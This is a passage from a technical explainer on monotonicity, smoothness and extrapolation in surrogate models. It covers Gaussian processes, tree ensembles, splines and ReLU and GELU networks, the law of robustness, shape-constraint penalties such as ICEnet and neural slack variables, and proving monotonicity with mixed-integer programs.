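| 75 m/s | 1,174 m | 1,406 m |
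| 80 m/s | 1,088 m | 1,600 m |
| 90 m/s | 1,063 m | 2,025 m |

The surrogate's slope never exceeds 46 metres of stopping distance per metre per second of landing speed, but beyond the data it estimates shorter stopping distances for faster landings. Its error band widens away from the data, which gives a careful user some warning.

A longer length scale would delay the fall but not prevent it. *Stationarity without mean reversion in improper Gaussian processes* (2023) argues that predictions revert to the mean under every regular stationary kernel, meaning one that depends only on the displacement between two inputs. Linear and polynomial models don't revert to the mean in this way.

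The same thing can happen in a gap between data points. *Gaussian Process with dissolution spline kernel* (2024) describes a Gaussian process with a prior mean of zero, fitted to curves of how much of a substance has dissolved over time. These curves should never fall. When the observations at two neighbouring times, 30 and 40, were removed, the prediction fell towards zero in the gap and was no longer monotone.

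One remedy is a better prior. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021) fits a Gaussian process to data with a linear trend and shows that the prediction returns to zero outside the data. It recommends either a non-constant mean or a kernel whose influence doesn't fade. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) instead estimates both the mean and the kernel from earlier datasets of the same kind. With a rising straight line as the prior mean, the braking surrogate's prediction would eventually rise with speed again. It could still dip first, as the bumps fade and the prediction drops back to the line.

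### Monotone Gaussian processes

Many constrained methods use the fact that the slope of a Gaussian process is itself a Gaussian process. The user picks a finite set of inputs, often called virtual points, and keeps only functions whose slope is nonnegative there. *A Survey of Constrained Gaussian Process Regression* (2020) describes this approach, and *Fast Gaussian Processes under Monotonicity Constraints* (Zhang, Everink and Jørgensen, 2025) speeds it up. Zhang and colleagues expect the curve to be approximately monotone if there are enough well-placed virtual points, because the kernel keeps it smooth. More recently, *Conditioning Gaussian Processes on Almost Anything* (2026) compares neighbouring values on a grid of 64 points and applies a softened version of the condition.

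These methods don't guarantee the curve's shape, since it can dip between the chosen points. To rule that out, the user needs a bound on the second derivative. If that derivative never exceeds *C* in absolute value and the points are a distance *h* apart, a slope of at least *Ch*/2 at every point proves that the slope is nonnegative between them. The constraint allows a slope of zero at the points, which isn't enough.

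Other methods enforce monotonicity everywhere on an interval. *Finite-dimensional Gaussian approximation with linear inequality constraints* (2017) replaces the random function with straight lines between its values at a set of knots. The resulting function is monotone exactly when the knot values are in order, the same kind of condition as for a look-up table. *Sequential construction and dimension reduction of Gaussian processes under constraints* (2020) gives the corresponding inequalities for any number of inputs, but a full grid of knots grows as quickly as a lattice. An additive Gaussian process avoids this growth. *Gaussian Process Regression with Soft Inequality and Monotonicity Constraints* (2024) notes that it can satisfy monotonicity everywhere and handle more inputs, although it can be difficult to sample from.

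Jensen (2026), in *Positive, monotone, and convex Gaussian process regression with Laplacian eigenfunctions*, keeps a smooth curve and enforces the constraint exactly, for one input. The curve is a sum of sine waves with random coefficients, and the signs of those coefficients don't reveal whether the sum is monotone. Jensen rewrites it as

f = g + γh,

where *h* is a fixed combination of the waves whose slope is positive throughout the interval. Adding enough of *h* makes any *g* monotone, so the whole constraint becomes a lower limit on the single number γ. The limit is the largest value of −*g*′/*h*′ on the interval. Finding it takes a global search, reduced to solving polynomial equations, and the program has to repeat the search each time it evaluates a candidate *g*. Jensen doesn't claim that this is generally faster than using knots.

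Even this exact guarantee holds only within the inner interval. The sine waves extend over a wider, padded interval and are all zero at both of its ends, so every curve in the model starts and ends at the same height. A curve that rises across the inner interval must therefore fall somewhere in the padding.

All these methods take more computation than an ordinary Gaussian process. A Gaussian process with such constraints is generally no longer Gaussian, so the usual formula for the prediction doesn't apply (*Finite-dimensional approximation of Gaussian processes with inequality constraints*, 2017). Programs typically draw many curves that satisfy the constraint and average them, and the average is monotone everywhere if every curve is.

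### Tree ensembles are monotone but jump

A regression tree divides the input space with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the speed is above 65, and returns a constant in each region, or leaf. Random forests average such trees, while gradient boosting adds up trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones.

A program can check that a single tree is increasing in one input by comparing pairs of leaves. If one leaf lies above another in that input and their ranges overlap in all the other inputs, the upper leaf must not have the smaller value. A tree with 64 leaves has only 2,016 pairs. Sums and averages of increasing functions are increasing, so, as Hall notes, an ensemble of monotone trees is monotone. The outermost leaves extend indefinitely, so the guarantee holds at every input, including those far beyond the data.

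However, trees have no slope bound. Fitted to the two stopping distances above, a tree that splits at 65 metres per second jumps by 325 metres there. A thousand trees with different thresholds could break this jump into steps of about a third of a metre, but trees trained on similar data often split in the same places, so their jumps add up. Ranftl and colleagues consider tree models' lack of smoothness a weakness for physical systems, though it helps when the reference function jumps.

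The tree's prediction is constant beyond its last threshold, so at 75 metres per second it underestimates the stopping distance by 181 metres, just as the clipped look-up table did.

### Splines depend on their end conditions

A spline with ordered coefficients can stop being monotone past its last knot, depending on how the software continues the curve. For example, the cubic 3*x*² − 2*x*³ rises from 0 to 1 between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, where its spline coefficients are in order (0, 0, 1, 1). If the software continues with the same formula, the curve falls back to 0 at *x* = 1.5 and reaches −4 at *x* = 2. If it continues in a straight line with the final slope, which is 0, the curve stays at 1.

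End conditions can also affect the fit inside the data. A cubic spline that passes through every data point needs two more conditions, and a common choice is zero curvature at both ends. For *v*²/4 at 60, 65 and 70 metres per second, this gives a slope of 34.4 at the last point instead of 35. The error is small, but it grows with distance if the software extends the curve in a straight line. Bahmani considers splines often unreliable outside the data for this reason, and uses monotone neural networks instead.

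### Parameter counts and the cost of checking

A cubic in fifteen inputs has 816 coefficients, and a lattice with two grid values per input has 32,768 entries. A program can still check the lattice for monotonicity by comparing neighbouring entries, while no comparably simple test works for all cubics. A model is easy to check when its shape reduces to simple conditions on its parameters, and a model with few parameters may not have this property.

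| Model | Smoothness | Monotonicity | Beyond the data | Cost of checking monotonicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | constant slope | everywhere, if the signs are right | continues in a straight line | read the signs |
| Quadratic | smooth, slope bounded on a box | on a box, if the worst corner passes | can turn outside the box | low |
| Cubic or higher polynomial | smooth, slope bounded on a box | not guaranteed | highest powers take over | NP-hard in general |
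| Polynomial with sum-of-squares constraints | smooth, slope bounded on a box | throughout the box | highest powers take over | semidefinite program during fitting |
| Additive monotone spline | smooth, slope bound from coefficients | between the end knots | depends on the continuation rule | compare neighbouring coefficients |
| Monotone lattice | continuous with kinks, slope bound from entries | inside the grid | constant if the software clips inputs | simple comparisons, but exponentially many |
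| Gaussian process, constant mean and standard kernel | smooth, slope bound from weights | not guaranteed | returns to the prior mean | search of the whole domain |
| The same, constrained at virtual points | smooth | only at those points | usually returns to the prior mean | separate proof between the points |
| Gaussian process with ordered knot values | continuous with kinks | between the end knots | depends on the continuation rule | simple comparisons, but many knots with many inputs |
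| Ensemble of monotone trees | jumps, no slope bound | everywhere | constant | compare leaves within each tree |

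## What does an ordinary neural network do where it has no data?

Suppose the training data are six points on the line *y* = *x*, at *x* = 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. The following ReLU network, which has four units in a single hidden layer, passes through all of them:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 2) + 4·ReLU(x − 3) − 2·ReLU(x − 4).

At *x* = 3, where there is no data point, the network returns 1. Any monotone model that fits the six points must return a value between 2 and 4.

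### Why the weights don't show the slope

The slope of *f* at any input is the sum of the output weights of the units that are on there. As *x* increases, the units switch on one at a time:

| Range of x | Units that are on | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| below 0 | none | 0 |
| 0 to 2 | first | 1 |
| 2 to 3 | first two | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| 3 to 4 | first three | 1 − 2 + 4 = 3 |
| above 4 | all four | 1 − 2 + 4 − 2 = 1 |

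No single weight shows any of this. The largest weight is 4, but the slope is never 4. The second and fourth units both have the weight −2, but *f* falls after the second switches on and rises after the fourth does. Even the signs of all four weights don't determine whether *f* ever falls. With weights 1, −1, 2 and −1, which have the same signs, the network would still pass through all six points, but its slopes would be 1, 0, 2 and 1, so it would never fall.

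The last three terms of *f* form an upside-down tent, like the one hidden between grid points in the braking example. Below *x* = 2 they are all off. Above *x* = 4 they are all on and add up to

−2(x − 2) + 4(x − 3) − 2(x − 4) = 0.

So the positive and negative weights cancel at every data point, and fail to cancel only inside the gap.

With one input and one hidden layer, this is easy to catch by sorting the kinks from left to right, adding up the weights and checking that no running total is negative. This is much like checking the order of a spline's coefficients. A spline's knots stay fixed during fitting, so the fitting program can impose the condition in advance. But training a network moves the kinks as well as changing the weights, and the kinks can change order.

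With more inputs, each unit in the first layer bends along a flat surface, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. These surfaces cut the input space into regions, each with its own pattern of on and off units. Vidot's braking network has 15 inputs and 30 units in its first layer, which allows up to 614 million patterns, and the second layer adds more. In each region, the slope in one input is the sum of the products of the weights along every path from that input to the output through units that are on. The network is monotone in that input only if this sum is nonnegative in every region that the box contains.

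A slope bound is easier to get, because multiplying the layers' stretching factors gives one. In the four-unit example these are 2 and 5, so the slope is at most 10 in size, though the true maximum is 3. Even the exact bound limits only the slope's size and not its sign, so it doesn't rule out the gentle decrease in the network's output between inputs 2 and 3.

### Beyond the data, a ReLU network becomes linear

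For every input above 4, the example network follows the line *y* = *x*. Below 0, all its units are off and it returns 0, so at *x* = −5 its output is 5 above that line.

Every ReLU network eventually becomes linear along any straight path that goes on forever. Its units have finitely many on-off patterns, and the inputs that share a pattern form a convex region where the network is linear. A straight path that leaves a convex region can't enter it again, so it must eventually stay in one region.

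This argument doesn't show how far out the last bend occurs. Adding −5·ReLU(*x* − 1000) to the example would leave the fit unchanged, but the network's output would start falling at *x* = 1,000. To say more, we need to know how the weights were chosen.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that as the distance *t* from the origin grows along a fixed direction *v*, the slope of a network trained this way approaches a constant β_v in that direction. The slope comes within ε of β_v once *t* is of order 1/ε, so halving ε roughly doubles the distance needed.

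The theorem assumes a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained with squared-error loss in the "neural tangent kernel" regime. In this regime the network is infinitely wide, its initial weights are random with a particular scale, and gradient descent takes infinitesimally small steps. Training is then equivalent to regression with a fixed kernel, so the trained network's prediction has a formula similar to that of a Gaussian process.

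Real networks don't meet these assumptions, but Xu and colleagues also trained finite networks with various depths, widths and learning rates. They fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range, and the fit was nearly perfect every time (*R*² above 0.99). The predictions became linear almost immediately outside that range.

A network like this can't follow a reference function that keeps curving. Even if it matched the braking formula up to 70 metres per second and then continued in a straight line with the formula's slope at that point, as the extended spline does, it would underestimate the stopping distance by 100 metres at 90 metres per second. The network's actual slope could be worse, since β_v depends on the training data and the theorem allows it to be negative.

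### When the network recovers a linear function

Xu and colleagues prove, in the same idealised regime, that a network can match a linear reference function everywhere if the function has no constant term. One version of the result needs only 2*d* training points for *d* inputs, but they must be *d* mutually perpendicular vectors and their negatives. The more practical version requires the training distribution to cover every direction from the origin in one connected region, as a cube around the origin does. The trained network then converges to the reference function as the number of training points grows.

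In their experiments, the errors were much larger when some inputs were always positive, always negative or fixed at a single value. Speed and weight are always positive, so raw aircraft data would fail the condition. Subtracting the average from each input before training moves the origin into the middle of the data. This helps unless some combinations of inputs never occur.

A linear model has much weaker data requirements. Without a constant term, it identifies the same function from any *d* linearly independent points, even if they all lie on one side of the origin.

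### Bounded outputs and smooth activations

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies infinitely wide networks with ReLU or similar activations. It proves that some training sets make the average output, taken over random initial weights, grow without bound away from the data. This isn't always a fault, since a correct straight line also grows without bound. If the network includes layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard mean and spread, the average output stays bounded across all inputs.

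Ziomek and colleagues also trained small ReLU networks on points from a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. The ordinary networks mostly continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the normalised ones quickly levelled off, like a clipped look-up table. The bound on the output depends on how training works, since Ziomek and colleagues show that some normalised networks fit the data perfectly but return arbitrarily large values elsewhere.

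Many newer networks use smooth activations instead of ReLU. One of the most common is GELU, which turns *z* into *z*·Φ(*z*), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The result is close to *z* when *z* is large and positive, and close to 0 when *z* is large and negative. A network of GELU units has derivatives of every order. One might expect it to grow on one side of the data and flatten out on the other.

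*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training networks on *x*² between −3 and 3. The output of a GELU network with 64 hidden units grew without bound on both sides of that range. The 34 units with positive input weights switched on to the right, and the other 30 switched on to the left. Far from the data, the output's slope was 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At *x* = 200, the network returned about 1,100, but the correct answer was 40,000.

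When the test was repeated with widths from 4 to 128 and three random starts for each width, 14 of the 15 networks diverged on both sides. In the exception, all the input weights ended up positive, so the network flattened out on the left. Within the tested range of −6 to 6, the GELU network was closer to the parabola than the alternatives, so a user who checked only slightly beyond the data would have got a favourable impression of it.

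Sigmoid units level off in both directions, and so did the output of a network built from them. It settled near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the training values at both ends of the data were 9.

Rocha and colleagues limit their claim about divergence to networks that predict an unbounded number and have no normalisation layers. They cite other work, on eight datasets with many inputs, in which the networks' predictions moved towards a constant instead, roughly the best single prediction for all the training data. They consider this more dangerous in some respects, because people are less likely to question a plausible middling value than a huge one.

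### An experiment with missing data

The four-unit network's weights were chosen to produce a dip. Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, studied what ordinary training produces. They took points from the curve log *x*, which always rises, and added random noise that grew with *x*. Some datasets had no data in the middle and others had none at one end. They drew the noise four times and trained ten networks on each draw, starting from different random weights.

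The unconstrained networks fitted the noise and were not monotone. Beyond the data, their direction depended mostly on the noise in the last one or two points. If the last point was low, the curve could turn downwards and keep falling. Their behaviour inside a gap in the data was harder to predict. A network with a built-in slope limit and monotonicity constraint always rose.

This is a small test with one input, and the networks had no strong regularisation (methods that discourage complicated fits). Kitouni and colleagues expect that regularisation would reduce the overfitting but would not, in general, make the network monotone. They also say the problem gets worse with more inputs and sparser data. A surrogate for a deterministic simulation would probably behave better than these networks, because its training values contain no random noise.

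### Fitting noise requires steep slopes

A theorem known as the law of robustness explains part of this result. It gives a lower limit on how steep a model must be somewhere if it fits noisy data too closely. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider *n* data points with *d* inputs each, and a model with *p* parameters. Let σ² be the noise level, meaning the average variance of the output when the input is fixed. If the model's mean squared error on the training data is at most σ² − ε, then with high probability its slope bound must satisfy

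L ≥ roughly (ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

where "roughly" hides constants and logarithms.

For example, with 10,000 data points of 100 inputs each, the factor √(*nd*/*p*) is 10 for a model with 10,000 parameters and 1 for a model with a million. Ten thousand parameters are typically enough to fit the data, but fitting it smoothly takes about a hundred times as many.

The main conditions are:

- The outputs lie between −1 and 1 and contain some noise.
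- The data points are independent draws from the same distribution.
- The inputs follow a distribution in which any function with a small slope bound is nearly constant on most of the space. This property, isoperimetry, holds for high-dimensional normal distributions and for uniform distributions on spheres and cubes. A mixture of not too many such distributions also works.
- The parameters are not astronomically large, and small changes in them cause only limited changes in the function.

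For deep networks, the number of layers also appears under the square root, in the denominator.

To sketch the proof, suppose the labels are random, each either 1 or −1, and fix a function with slope bound *L* before seeing the data. Because of isoperimetry, this function can't be near 1 on a large part of the space and near −1 on another large part, so the probability that it matches all *n* labels is at most about exp(−*nd*/*L*²). A model with *p* parameters can represent only about exp(*p*) meaningfully different functions, again ignoring logarithms. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the data, *p* must be at least about *nd*/*L*², and solving for *L* gives the law.

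Smooth fits exist for models with about *nd* parameters. In high dimensions, random points on a sphere are usually far apart, so Bubeck and Sellke place a separate smooth bump of the right height at each one. The result fits every label with a small slope bound, but it returns 0 everywhere away from the data, so it would be useless as a surrogate.

### Networks with arbitrarily large weights

The condition on parameter size is needed because three-layer networks with enormous weights can violate the law, as Bubeck and Sellke show. It was unclear whether two-layer networks could too until Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved that they can't if their activation consists of straight pieces, as ReLU does. For *m* hidden units, the slope bound must be at least of order √(*n*/*m*), apart from one logarithmic factor. Such a network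 has about *md* parameters, so this is the same scaling as before. The proof covers inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere in at least three dimensions, or from a normal distribution.

It relies on the fact that kinks in different places can't cancel. We first merge any units that bend along the same surface, so that 1,001·ReLU(*x*) − 1,000·ReLU(*x*) becomes ReLU(*x*), and rescale each unit's input weights to length 1. At a typical point on one unit's kink, no other unit bends, so the slope changes there by that unit's output weight. If the slope always lies between −*L* and *L*, this change is at most 2*L*. In the four-unit example, the slope jumps from −1 to 3 at *x* = 3, a change of 4, which is less than twice the slope bound, 6. The merged weights are therefore bounded however large the original weights were, and a counting argument like the one above works again.

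The corresponding question for smooth activations is still open except in special cases, as is whether the logarithm is necessary.

### What the law leaves out

The noise condition matters most for surrogates. Data from a deterministic simulation have no noise, so the law doesn't apply to them. A smooth model may fit such data perfectly with few parameters, as a straight line fits the six points at the start of this section. The law also doesn't apply to noisy data if training stops once the error reaches the noise level.

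The law also allows a large network to be smooth but doesn't guarantee that it will be. A network with a billion parameters can still dip in a gap in the data. The law concerns only the steepest slope anywhere, and doesn't give that slope's location or direction.

Real inputs may not satisfy isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop that condition for inputs in a bounded region and get a weaker limit, of order √(*n*/*p*). They also prove a limit of order *n*^(1/*d*) that holds for every model of any size, including splines and polynomials. When many data points lie close together, some neighbours have different noise, and any function that fits both must be steep between them. With 10,000 points and four inputs, *n*^(1/*d*) is 10.

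A small slope bound doesn't ensure good predictions on new data either. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies a model's error when someone may shift each input slightly in the worst direction. It proves that if the model fits the training data to below the noise level, and its slope bound times the size of the shift is small enough, its error under such shifts must be larger on new data than on the training data.

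### Training usually favours smooth functions

Gradient descent would be unlikely to find the four-unit network from ordinary starting weights, because building the tent would not reduce the error at any data point. The example therefore doesn't show that trained networks have many hidden dips.

Researchers have repeatedly found that networks learn slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones, a tendency they call spectral bias or the frequency principle. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reviews evidence for it across different architectures, loss functions and training methods. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) reports that the rapidly varying components of the error often remain after the training loss stops improving, and that ReLU's kinks weaken spectral bias compared with smooth activations.

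*Is the Frequency Principle always valid?* (Zhai, 2025) finds that ReLU networks with one hidden layer, on the surface of a sphere, usually learn slow components first, but that some starting weights and some patterns of error reverse the order. Zhai concludes that the principle is "a tendency rather than a rule". Researchers also disagree about what the tendency favours because they define "smooth" differently, as *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) points out.

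Large networks can also be smoother than medium-sized ones. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) estimates slope bounds for image classifiers of different sizes. The bounds peak for networks just large enough to fit their training data, then fall as size increases. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) finds that very large networks fit even random labels more smoothly than smaller ones. Both results are consistent with the law of robustness, under which extra parameters make smoother fits possible.

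### A case where small weights ensure the right shape

*Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) gives an exact description of the smoothest fits for networks with one input, one hidden layer of ReLU units and a separate linear term *ax* + *b*. Among the networks that pass through the data, those with the smallest sum of squared weights in the ReLU units are also those whose slope changes least in total. In the four-unit example, the changes in slope are 1, 2, 4 and 2, for a total of 9. The line *y* = *x* has no changes in slope, so it is the smoothest fit.

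More generally, Hanin proves that within each gap between neighbouring data points, the slope of a smallest-weight fit stays within the range set by the slopes of the straight lines joining the data points in that gap and in the gaps on either side. If the data never decrease, the fit never decreases either, and its slope bound is no larger than the reference function's.

Outside the data, the smallest-weight fit continues the line through the last two points, so noise could cause large errors. If noise pushes the last point below the one before it, the fit decreases without limit, which agrees with what Kitouni and colleagues saw in their trained networks.

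The result applies to networks with one input variable and to exact minimisers. Users often approximate these minimisers with weight decay, which penalises squared weights during training. Hanin considers it plausible that gradient descent with a gradually vanishing penalty finds these minimisers, but leaves the question open.

### More inputs weaken the tendency

Even without a penalty, gradient descent with step size η can settle only where the training loss, as a function of the weights, has curvature of at most 2/η, so larger steps favour flatter solutions. Earlier researchers showed that, for networks with one input variable, this flatness limits how irregular the fitted function can be well inside the range of the training data.

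*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to more inputs and to the edge of the data, for networks with one hidden layer. Flatness still restricts the function, but the restriction weakens towards the edge, where the function can be arbitrarily irregular. With fifteen inputs, most of a box's volume lies near its edge, so the restriction is weak over most of the box.

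In many dimensions, a ReLU unit can easily switch on for only a few data points. Such a unit can have a very large weight while barely affecting the curvature of the loss. Liang and colleagues call this "neural shattering" and observed it in training. A network trained with a large step size had a mean squared error of about 1.1, compared with 0.055 for one trained with an explicit penalty on the weights. They also prove that for the hardest functions in their class, the error can't shrink faster than *n*^(−2/(*d*+1)), where *n* is the number of data points and *d* is the number of inputs. With fifteen inputs, halving the error could take 256 times as much data.

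### Why a tendency is not a guarantee

The theorems about training apply to infinitely wide networks, exact minimisers or worst-case averages, and the experiments show what usually happened. A verifier, however, checks one finite network whose weights came from one random start. Within each test, Kitouni and colleagues' networks had the same data and architecture, but their predictions still differed in the gap between the training data.

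Spectral bias favors slowly varying functions, but these also need not be monotonic. A long, gentle wave has only a low frequency, yet it falls half the time. If the noise or spacing of the data introduces such a wave into the fit, spectral bias doesn't remove it.

Training does not necessarily repair a bad fit, either. The four-unit network has zero error on its six data points, so the gradient of the squared error is also zero, and gradient descent started from those weights would leave them unchanged. Weight decay would start to shrink the dip, but how much would depend on the penalty's strength and the length of training. Proving that no dip remains would still require a separate analysis of the weights.

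## Can an ordinary network be trained towards the right shape and then checked?

Engineers can push an ordinary network towards the right shape by adding a soft penalty to the training loss, and then run a program that searches the whole input box for violations. If the search finishes without finding any, the network is guaranteed to have that shape everywhere in the box. The search can take seconds for a small network but may never finish for a large one.

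### Penalties on the slope

With a soft penalty, training minimises

error on the data + λ · (penalty for the wrong shape),

where the weight λ sets how much the shape matters. For a function that should increase, a common penalty is the average of max(0, −slope)² over some chosen inputs. It is zero wherever the slope is nonnegative.

The penalty's effect depends heavily on the inputs where it is evaluated. The four-unit network from the last section passes through six points on the line *y* = *x* but falls from 2 to 1 between the inputs 2 and 3. Software usually counts a ReLU unit as off at its kink, so the computed slopes at the six data points are 0, 1, 1, 3, 1 and 1. None of these is negative, so a penalty evaluated only at the data points would be zero and change nothing. If training instead drew random inputs between 0 and 6, about one in six would fall between 2 and 3, and the penalty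 would start to remove the dip there.

### ICEnet and motor insurance

Richman and Wüthrich's *Smoothness and monotonicity constraints for neural networks using ICEnet* presents ICEnet, a method designed for actuaries who want insurance prices to change gradually and in the expected direction. For each policy in the training data, the program makes copies in which one variable, such as the driver's age, runs through its possible values while the others, such as the car and the region, stay fixed. The network makes a prediction for each copy, giving a sequence *y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃ and so on.

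ICEnet applies two penalties to this sequence. For an increasing variable, the monotonicity penalty adds up every drop, max(0, *y*ᵤ₋₁ − *y*ᵤ). The roughness penalty adds up the squares of the third differences,

yᵤ − 3yᵤ₋₁ + 3yᵤ₋₂ − yᵤ₋₃,

as actuaries have done for a century when smoothing mortality tables. The third differences are zero for evenly spaced points on any straight line or parabola, however steep. The penalty therefore discourages wiggles but doesn't limit the slope.

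The main test used French motor insurance data, with 610,206 policies for training and 67,801 for testing. The network had three hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units and predicted how often a policyholder would make a claim. Richman and Wüthrich used penalties to smooth the effects of five variables and to encourage predictions to rise with three of them: the driver's bonus-malus score (which rises after claims), population density and vehicle power. The penalties required 383 extra predictions per policy, or 234 million in all. A training run took about 12 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with 3 minutes on an ordinary processor for the same network without penalties.

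The penalties barely reduced accuracy. Over ten runs, the average test error, measured as Poisson deviance, was 0.2388 with both penalties and 0.2387 without them, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. With only the monotonicity penalty it was 0.2385, slightly lower than the ordinary network's, so the small increase in error comes from the smoothing penalty.

A wrong assumption reduces accuracy more. Richman and Wüthrich ran a simulation in which the noise alone contributes an error of about 1. When they forced the network's output to increase with a variable whose true effect goes up and down, the test error rose from 1.03 to 1.13.

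They also warn that the method "does not guarantee smoothness or monotonicity" if the penalty weights are poorly chosen. Even with well-chosen weights, the penalties only cover changes to one variable at a time, starting from a real policy. The values used for the five variables can be combined in 851 million ways, before counting regions and vehicle brands, and most of these combinations never appear in training.

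### Neural slack variables

Once the slope is nonnegative at the sampled inputs, an ordinary penalty is zero and no longer influences the weights. Later training steps that improve the fit can then push the slope below zero again. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026) call this "drift" and propose a remedy in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*.

The method trains a second network alongside the first. The second network's output is a small positive number plus a square, so it is always positive. The training loss includes the squared difference between this output and the first network's slope, which pulls the two towards each other. Because the second network is small, it never matches the slope exactly, so the loss still pulls the slope towards a positive value after all the violations have gone.

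The main monotonicity test had one input, between −1 and 1, and 100 noisy observations of a curve with a slightly falling section in the middle. The methods enforced the condition at 200 points, and Wiedemann and colleagues then measured the slope at 10,000 points. They repeated this with 100 random starts:

| Training method | Runs with no violations at 10,000 points | Average share of points in violation | Mean training error | Time per run |
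| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No constraint | 0 of 100 | 24% | 0.078 | 23 s |
| Penalty | 2 of 100 | 0.6% | 0.092 | 32 s |
| Augmented Lagrangian, which adapts the penalty at each point | 73 of 100 | 0.5% | 0.093 | 33 s |
| Neural slack variable | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0.096 | 45 s |
| Monotone architecture | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0.085 | 28 s |

The ordinary penalty removed most of the problem, and its worst remaining slopes averaged only −0.0003, but it almost never removed every violation. The neural slack variable never left a violation at the measured points, but a network that is monotone by construction fitted the data better, trained faster and needed no measurement. Slack variables are therefore mainly useful for constraints that no known architecture can guarantee, such as the no-arbitrage conditions on option prices that Wiedemann and colleagues also study.

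### What sampled points leave open

Zero violations at 10,000 points is strong evidence that a function of one input has no wide dip, but it isn't a proof, because a dip narrower than the 0.0002 spacing can fit between two points. When Wiedemann and colleagues trained a network with rapidly varying sine activations, the ordinary penalty fell to zero on its coarser, fixed grid while violations remained between the grid points.

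A curvature bound *C* can guarantee monotonicity between the 10,000 points, as it did for Gaussian processes with virtual points, if the slope is at least 0.0001·*C* at every point. Training required a minimum slope of only 0.000001. That would be enough if *C* were at most 0.01, which would make the function almost a straight line.

Sampling becomes much weaker as the number of inputs grows. With fifteen inputs, a grid of 10,000 points has fewer than two values per input. Random sampling can still find violations that cover a large enough region. The output of Vidot's braking network moves in the wrong direction in at least 1.39% of the input space, and the chance that 1,024 random points would all miss a region that size is less than one in a million. The same number of points would almost certainly miss a dip that fills a billionth of the input space.

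Varying one input at a time from a few typical cases can also be misleading. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* describes a network trained with a penalty to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, using 13 inputs, four of which should only raise the risk. Starting from one defendant's record, the prediction moved in the right direction when each of the four inputs was varied alone, but lowering several of them together raised the predicted risk. The violation occurred at a combination of inputs that the single-input plots didn't cover.

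### Finding the lowest slope on a box

To prove monotonicity, a program has to consider every input in the box. For an increasing function, it can do this by finding the lowest slope:

m = the minimum of ∂f/∂xᵢ over all x in the box.

If *m* ≥ 0, the network is monotone in *x*ᵢ throughout the box. The program doesn't need the exact value of *m*, because a proven lower bound of zero or more is enough.

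In a ReLU network, the slope depends only on which units are on. For the four-unit example, take the box from 0 to 6, where the first unit is always on. Let *z*₂, *z*₃ and *z*₄ be 1 when the corresponding unit is on and 0 when it is off. The slope is then

1 − 2z₂ + 4z₃ − 2z₄.

The quickest lower bound on the slope assumes that the three units switch independently. The worst case then has the second and fourth units on and the third off, which gives 1 − 2 − 2 = −3. No input produces that pattern, because the fourth unit is on only above 4 and the third is on everywhere above 3. If we account for the order in which the units switch on, the lowest slope is −1, between 2 and 3.

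Here the loose bound correctly rejects the network, which does fall. But it can also reject a network that never falls, such as the version with weights 1, −1, 2 and −1. Treating the units as free gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which doesn't show whether the network falls.

A mixed-integer linear program ties the switches to the input. (This is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.) For the third unit, the constraints are

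x − 3 ≤ 3z₃ and x − 3 ≥ −3(1 − z₃).

The constraints force *x* to be at most 3 if *z*₃ = 0 and at least 3 if *z*₃ = 1. The other units have similar constraints. A solver usually begins by letting each switch take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program that it can solve quickly. In the example, this relaxed problem has its minimum at *x* = 3, with the fourth unit's switch at 0.75, which gives a bound of −2.5.

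The solver then splits the problem at *x* = 3. When *x* is at most 3, the third and fourth units are off and the slope is 1 − 2*z*₂, which is at least −1. When *x* is at least 3, the first three units are on and the slope is 3 − 2*z*₄, which is at least 1. This one split is enough to find the exact lowest slope, −1. The same split also shows that the monotone network's lowest slope is 0.

This method, branch and bound, splits further only where the bound is still too low. At worst, each undecided unit doubles the number of cases, so 100 of them could produce about 10³⁰ cases. Solvers do well when their bounds are tight enough to discard most cases early.

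### Why no known method is always fast

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves that deciding whether a ReLU network is monotone in a given input is co-NP-complete. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) had already proved this for a more general kind of monotonicity rule. If a network is not monotone, a short proof is a list of the units that are on at each of two inputs between which the output moves the wrong way. A linear program can then recover such a pair of inputs from the list. Nobody knows of equally short proofs for all networks that are monotone.

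The hardness proof turns logic puzzles into networks. The satisfiability problem asks whether some choice of true or false for a set of variables makes a formula true. In the version used here, the formula is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or", and every clause must be true. Wurm's construction has five steps:

1. Each logical variable becomes an input *z*, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
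2. ReLU units compute 2*z* − 1 and 1 − 2*z*, each cut off below 0 and above 1. The first represents the variable and the second its negation. They are never both positive.
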